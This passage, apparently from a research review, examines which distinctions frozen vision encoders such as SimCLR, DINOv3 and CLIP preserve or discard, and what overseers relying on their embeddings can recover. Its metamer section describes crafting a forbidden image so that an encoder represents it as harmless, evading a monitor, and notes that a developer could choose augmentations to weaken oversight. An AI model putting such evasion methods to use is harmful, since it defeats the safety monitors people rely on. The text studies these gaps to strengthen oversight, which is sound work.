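Results differ on how much JPEG compression alone matters. Huang and colleagues' best detector fell from 87.5% to 69.8% at a quality setting of 70, which is surprising if it relies on coarse structure. Cozzolino and colleagues' DINOv3 detector remained fairly stable even at 55. Huang and colleagues' detector may have partly learned differences in compression, since it was trained on 2,000 images, whereas Cozzolino and colleagues used about 324,000 from a dataset corrected for known biases.

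It is also unclear whether to leave the encoder frozen. Zhou and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered DINOv3's accuracy on one set of online pictures from 91.4% to as low as 71.8%. Cozzolino and colleagues found that LoRA raised the average AUC from 0.988 to 0.995. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes the same disagreement across the field and reports that DINOv3 detectors lead the latest robustness benchmark almost uniformly.

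### Training data or augmentation

DINOv2 and DINOv3 were both trained with strong augmentations, yet their accuracy on online pictures differs by 30 points. Most of that gap must come from something other than the list of augmentations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer encoders were trained on many generated pictures, because these became common on the web from 2023. A self-supervised encoder could then learn to separate them from photographs without labels.

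The paper's main evidence that exposure to generated images in pretraining helps encoders recognise them comes from comparing two DINOv3 models of the same size, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. In one online collection, a linear classifier recognised 89.5% of generated images using the web model's features, but only 12.1% using the satellite model's. The satellite data also lacked ordinary photographs of people, rooms or streets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure to generated images. A fairer test would remove only the generated images from the web data.

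*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of augmentation itself. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen encoders to identify how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Classifiers on the best caption-trained encoders exceeded 80% accuracy on all three tasks, while those on self-supervised encoders generally did worst. The researchers then trained the same CLIP-style encoder with and without colour jitter, greyscale and blur. Adding these augmentations made the classifiers much less accurate. It also made them worse at identifying camera settings, though less consistently.

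This supports the simple prediction for traces of processing. Ramos and colleagues presume that the same sensitivity helps CLIP recognise generated images, but didn't test that. DINOv3's results suggest that an encoder can be fairly insensitive to compression and sharpening and still distinguish generated images by their coarse statistics. Ramos and colleagues also note that SigLIP keeps less information about compression than other caption-trained encoders, although its training doesn't use heavy augmentations either.

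A direct test would be to train one encoder several times on the same images, each time leaving out one of blur, colour changes or resizing, and then measure how well each version recognises generated pictures at full resolution. Ramos and colleagues changed three augmentations together and didn't test their encoders on generated pictures. Moutakanni and colleagues separated colour changes from resizing in DINOv2, but tested the encoders on other tasks. Running a generated-image benchmark on those encoders would provide much of the missing comparison, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of blur.

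## What an overseer can recover from a pretrained encoder

A frozen encoder can be good at recognising generated images even though nobody designed it for that. The opposite could also happen, with an overseer relying on an encoder that lacks the one distinction the job requires. The worry can take the form of an argument:

1. Designers choose augmentations before anyone knows the encoder's later uses.
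2. Training with those augmentations removes some distinctions from the encoder's representations.
3. Some of the removed distinctions matter for safety.
4. Overseers see inputs only through these representations.
5. Therefore, overseers cannot see some distinctions that matter for safety.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because later processing cannot restore information that a representation lacks. The premise about timing is largely true, although overseers can choose among encoders. For example, a laboratory that needs to measure staining can reject an encoder if it knows the encoder was trained on greyscale views. Whether the other premises hold depends on where training removes information, how completely it does so, and what else the overseer has to work with.

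### Encoder and projection head

Chen and colleagues tested how much information about alterations to an image remains in the outputs of SimCLR's encoder and projection head. They trained small nonlinear networks to identify the alteration from each output. Both outputs had 2,048 numbers, so any information lost in the head was not due to a smaller output. One of the alterations, conversion to greyscale, was already part of SimCLR's pretraining, and the researchers added the other three for this test.

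| What to identify | Guessing | Encoder | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The networks could identify rotation no better than chance from the head's output, but could still learn a good deal about it from the encoder's output. The encoder may have lost some information too. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, adding rotation to pretraining lowered accuracy on a similar test of the encoder by 18 points.

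Greyscale is a surprising exception. The program turns each view grey independently, so recording whether a view was turned grey doesn't help with matching, yet this could still be recovered from the head's output 97.4% of the time. Even the layer that the loss acts on directly may not become invariant to a standard augmentation.

In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues trained linear probes on successive layers of the encoder and a three-layer head. For self-supervised networks, ImageNet accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at the end of the head than at the encoder's output. But the encoder's output wasn't always the best layer to probe. With SimCLR, probes for satellite images and for rendered scenes of simple objects did best on the first layer of the head. On another set of rendered objects, probes predicted rotation best from the encoder's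 last block and the colour of the lamp best from the block before it.

Later layers can't add information, so if a linear probe does better on a later layer than on an earlier one, the information has only become easier for a linear classifier to use. An overseer who tests a single layer could therefore conclude too quickly that the encoder has lost information.

The choice of positive pairs affects how much information the head removes. When Bordes and colleagues paired different photographs of the same ImageNet class, the head's output became better than the encoder's at recognising those classes. Pictures generated from the last layers of the head no longer showed a golden retriever's breed after training with ordinary augmentations, but the breed was still visible at every layer they examined when pairs were chosen by class. This is as expected, since ImageNet's classes include dog breeds.

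### Pictures generated from a representation

Probes can test only for distinctions that someone has thought of and labelled. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) tried to show what a representation contains without using labels. They trained a diffusion model to generate images from a representation, then generated several images from the same representation. Features that stay the same across these images are probably in the representation, and features that vary are probably missing from it.

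Images generated from the encoder's output varied little, even preserving an animal's pose and size, while those generated from the head's output varied much more. Bordes and colleagues also altered a photograph before encoding it and checked whether the generated images changed accordingly. The encoders had kept the object's scale, the background colours and whether the picture was grey, but seemed insensitive to vertical shifts. The researchers conclude that it is a mistake to call these encoders invariant to their training augmentations.

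They also report that the head seems to have discarded whether a picture is grey, whereas Chen and colleagues' classifier could still detect this from a head's output. The results may differ because the two studies used different networks, or because a classifier trained for one question can find a faint trace that a generator doesn't use. The pictures can also show information that the representation lacks. A generator trained mostly on yellow bananas may keep producing yellow ones even if the representation contains no colour. The pictures can therefore help an overseer find distinctions to test, but they can't replace the test.

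### The head as an information bottleneck

A head that removes information may help the encoder keep it. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head Is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, prove a lower limit on how much the encoder's output $Z_1$ reveals about a later label $Y$:

$$I(Y;Z_1) \geq I(Z_1;R) - I(Z_1;Z_2) + I(R;Y)$$

Here $Z_2$ is the head's output and $R$ is the training target, which specifies which views belong together. The limit rises when the head passes on less of the encoder's output while the encoder keeps what the target requires. The researchers conclude that a good head should filter out everything irrelevant to the contrastive task.

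Suppose the encoder for the coloured shapes records shape and colour, one bit each, and the training target depends only on shape. If the head passes on both, the lower limit for recognising shape is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 bits. If it passes on only shape, the limit is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. For recognising colour, the last term is zero, so even the head that passes on only shape gives a limit of 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoder has kept colour, even though it has kept it perfectly here.

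In the paper's model, $I(Z_1;R)$ is never larger than $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, so the theorem's limit can't exceed $I(R;Y)$, the information that the training target itself gives about the label. The theorem therefore gives an overseer no assurance about distinctions unrelated to that target. The proof also assumes that the target depends on the image only through the network's outputs. This is a strong simplification, because the program decides which views belong together before the network processes them.

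In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, tighter heads improved the encoder for ordinary classification. A head that let only a few of its internal values through raised SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.1% to 62.0%, but accuracy fell again when the head filtered too much. They tested only the recognition of ordinary classes, so it isn't clear whether tighter heads also leave more information about colour or orientation in the encoder.

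### Lost information and information that is hard to read

Training can also weaken a feature without removing it. In *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023) froze an encoder and trained a linear head on its output with a contrastive loss, which made the head stretch some directions in the representation and shrink others. In a simulation with two clusters of points, strong augmentation and a high temperature widened the gap between the clusters, while weak augmentation and a low temperature narrowed it. Narrowing the gap made later classification less accurate, even though a linear head that only rescales directions destroys no information.

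Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first is 10 for a circle and −10 for a square, and the second is 0.1 for red and −0.1 for green. The cosine similarity between a red circle and a green circle is 0.9998, so a filter for near-duplicates would treat them as the same. A classifier that reads only the second number would still get the colour right every time. If a database rounds both numbers to the nearest integer to save space, the second becomes 0 for both colours, and no classifier can recover the colour.

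An overseer can test whether an encoder preserves a distinction by collecting inputs that differ in it but are otherwise alike, then training increasingly flexible classifiers on the encoder's representations of them. If the classifiers fail, the information may still be present, so the test is better at showing that an encoder preserves a distinction than at showing that it doesn't.

### Embeddings, layers, weights and inputs

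How much an overseer can do about a missing distinction depends on what they have access to. A company that buys embeddings from an online service may receive only one list of numbers per image, while a hospital that runs an open encoder has the scans and the whole network.

| The overseer has | It can | It cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Final embeddings | Train classifiers on them or give their numbers different weights | Anything the encoder removed before its output |
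| Outputs of every layer and patch | Also look for details in earlier layers and individual patches | Anything removed by resizing the image or by the first layers |
| The encoder's weights | Also retrain the encoder and search for inputs it confuses | Details of old inputs stored only as embeddings |
| The raw inputs | Use another encoder or have people look | Anything the camera or sensor didn't record |

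*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) shows that access to the patches can make a large difference. Its tests used pairs of photographs of household objects in different positions, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. A model had to choose the right caption for both photographs, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. CLIP got 1.9% of left-right pairs right, because it usually gave the same caption the higher score for both photographs. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through the same frozen CLIP encoder, got 93.2% right.

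CLIP compares captions with a single summary of the image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives representations of 576 patches. A version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on the summary alone succeeded for 8.7% of pairs, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on the patches. The summary may still contain the needed information in a form that this training couldn't use, since a probe designed for mirror images has succeeded on similar encoders. Training CLIP further on LLaVA-1.5's data didn't help, even with captions that had left and right swapped.

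Li and colleagues then turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that produces one embedding for each image. It succeeded on 95.1% of the pairs when it received the question along with the image, and on none when it received only the image. A single embedding is evidently enough when the model has the question while producing it. Embeddings archived without a question may be much less useful for questions that arise later, which is a good reason to keep the original images where law and privacy allow.

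Many overseers can look at the inputs as well as the representations, and they use a frozen encoder because it is convenient and takes little compute. Those who buy embeddings or inherit an archive of them are the most likely to have only the representations. Even overseers with full access need some reason to suspect that the encoder is missing something.

### Pairs of images that one encoder confuses

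Comparing an encoder with a second one can suggest which distinctions the first ignores. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a large collection of web images for pairs that CLIP represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) and DINOv2 represents quite differently (below 0.6). People then inspected the pairs and wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The final test has 300 questions about 150 pairs.

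People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Of the language models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%. Those models are now old, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would do.

The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine groups, including orientation, number, viewpoint, text and colour. Larger CLIP-style encoders did better on only two of them, colour and the state of an object. With only 15 pairs in each group, one pair changes a score by almost 7 points. Language models built on CLIP tended to fail in the same groups as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. That fits the idea that they inherit CLIP's weaknesses, but some kinds of question may be harder for every model.

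Adding DINOv2's patch representations to CLIP's raised the first LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7% without making it worse at following instructions. LLaVA-1.5 improved less, from 24.7% to 28.0%. DINOv2 therefore supplied something useful, although the combined models scored at most slightly above guessing. Li and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 improved about as much with a method of generating answers that gives the image more influence, so part of the problem was how the language model used CLIP's output. They also object that Tong and colleagues compared only the encoders' summaries, when the patch representations may still contain the missing details.

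DINOv2 trains with stronger augmentations than CLIP, yet it separated pairs of images that CLIP confused, so these pairs are weak evidence about augmentations. CLIP learns from captions, which often don't mention details such as which way a dog is facing. Captions can affect what an encoder ignores as much as augmentations do.

The method can find only pairs that the first encoder confuses and the second separates. If both encoders ignore a faint stain, the search will never return a pair that differs only in the stain. Someone worried about DINOv2 could reverse the search to look for pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates. This would require new thresholds, because the two encoders' similarities may not be on the same scale.

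The search is easy to reuse. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) describes taking the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity from a similar search and writing 800 questions about them by hand. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) lists 14 kinds of error in CLIP's embeddings, including errors about direction of movement, facial expression and the number of people. A security team could use the list to decide what to test, but it would have to measure how often its own encoder makes each error.

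### Inputs built to look identical to a model

Someone with an encoder's weights can also construct inputs that it confuses. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call such inputs model metamers, after the term for colours that differ physically but look the same to people. They made them as follows:

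1. They gave a network a photograph and recorded its activations at a chosen layer.
2. They started from an image of random noise and changed its pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same activations.
3. They checked that the activations matched far better than those of two randomly chosen images, and that a classifier on the network gave both images the same label.
4. They asked people to assign the new image to one of 16 categories.

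All later layers compute from the matched layer, so they also respond the same way to both images. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the metamers. People usually recognised metamers made from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise.

The self-supervised encoders, which included SimCLR, MoCo-v2 and BYOL, gave much the same result as networks trained with labels. No one trained SimCLR to treat a dog and a patch of noise as the same thing, so an encoder's invariances go well beyond its augmentations. Adversarial training, which uses small changes chosen to mislead the network, made the metamers more recognisable than adding random noise to the training images did. But even with adversarial training, people couldn't recognise all the metamers from late layers.

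How strange the images look depends partly on the search method. In Feather and colleagues' tests, a preference for smooth images made metamers easier to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images as different as possible from the original. For the late layers of ordinary networks, its images were further from the original than metamers are, but other networks recognised them much more often. Neither search reveals everything an encoder ignores.

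A monitor rarely sees noise images in ordinary use, but an attacker with the encoder's weights could start from a forbidden picture instead of noise and adjust it until the encoder represents it like a harmless one. A monitor that relied only on that encoder would then miss the picture. Feather and colleagues studied human perception, so their results don't show how easily such an attack would defeat a real monitor.

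A second encoder would often detect the difference, because many of these invariances are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that when other networks failed to recognise a metamer, people usually did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers matched to several networks at once can look natural, even when made from late layers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, which some anomaly detectors search for fraudulent accounts.

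In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured how far different kinds of network share invariances. They used the features of 80 image classifiers, grouped into 15 families by architecture, to predict people's brain responses to photographs. For each family, they made images that left its predictions almost unchanged, then checked the predictions of the other families. The average change was 0.09 for the same family and 0.41 for other families, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the mean squared difference between two unrelated photographs.

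The pattern was stable across photographs, and some pairs of families consistently shared more than their general tendencies would suggest. An overseer could therefore use a sample of images to measure which second encoder best complements the first. These networks were all classifiers, and the scores depend on how the researchers fitted the networks to the brain data. The scores can't show whether changing the augmentations would make two encoders as complementary as changing the architecture does.

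### From a missing distinction to a missed danger

Some distinctions would matter for safety if an encoder lost them, such as the side of the body in a scan or the "not" in an instruction. The guard that Frias audited is the closest example of a real failure of this kind, but Frias didn't vary the encoder's training, so nobody can attribute the failure to its training pairs. Yoo and colleagues' biased anomaly detectors don't quite fit the argument either, because the detectors' own designers chose the augmentations. Ramos and colleagues compared encoders trained with and without certain augmentations, but not on fabricated pictures.

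The evidence for each step of the argument comes from a different system. None of these studies trains a safety monitor on encoders that differ only in their augmentations and then counts the dangerous cases the monitor misses. Such a study would be most useful if it also varied the monitor's access to the encoder, because a distinction missing from the summary may still be present in the patches or an earlier layer.

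Documentation could help overseers before they run any tests. Chen and colleagues, for example, described SimCLR's augmentations in an appendix and released their code. A useful description includes how strong each augmentation is, how often it is applied, and whether both views of an input receive the same one. An overseer who can use the encoder only through an online service has to rely on what the provider discloses.

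Even a complete list of settings would omit invariances that nobody chose, such as the reduced sensitivity to rotation that Ericsson and Gouk found. Developers could also publish measurements, such as how well a probe detects rotation, mirroring, colour changes and compression from the final embedding and earlier layers. Overseers would still have to test distinctions specific to their own work.

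### When ignoring a difference helps

Augmentations can hide a distinction from an overseer without anyone intending it, just as a parked van can hide a road sign. Designers usually choose augmentations to improve accuracy, and some of the resulting invariances surprise them. The danger is the same whether or not the hiding was intended, but intent affects the remedy. An honest developer can publish measurements and correct mistakes, whereas a developer who wanted to weaken oversight could choose augmentations for that purpose and describe them vaguely. In many of the measured cases, "hard to read" is more accurate than "hidden", because the encoder still contains part of the distinction.

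Invariance can also improve oversight. A filter for known illegal images should recognise a picture after someone has cropped it, mirrored it or changed its colours, or it would be easy to evade. A monitor that detects spoken threats should recognise the words whoever says them, although an investigator trying to identify the speaker needs the differences between voices that the monitor ignores. Insensitivity to colour also keeps an encoder from relying on shortcuts, such as matching crops by their overall colour, which SimCLR can do when trained without colour distortion.

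Self-supervised encoders may also resist some deliberate tampering. Bordes and colleagues made small changes to a photograph of a dog to mislead each network, then generated pictures from the altered photograph's representation. The pictures showed a lion when the network had been trained on labels, but with SimCLR and SwAV they still showed dogs until the changes became visible to people. This evidence comes only from a simple attack and a few illustrated examples, and it doesn't rule out attacks that target an encoder's representation directly.

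Privacy is another reason to want an encoder to discard information. A shop that counts its visitors doesn't need to store their faces, and an embedding without facial details would be safer to keep than a photograph. But ordinary augmentations provide little assurance that an encoder will discard such details. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) describes extracting the meaning of images from their embeddings, without reconstructing the pictures, by using a simple alignment step, a small retrieval model and ready-made language models. An intruder can recover a distinction from the same traces an overseer uses, so an organisation that wants to protect a personal detail has to test carefully that it is absent from the embeddings.
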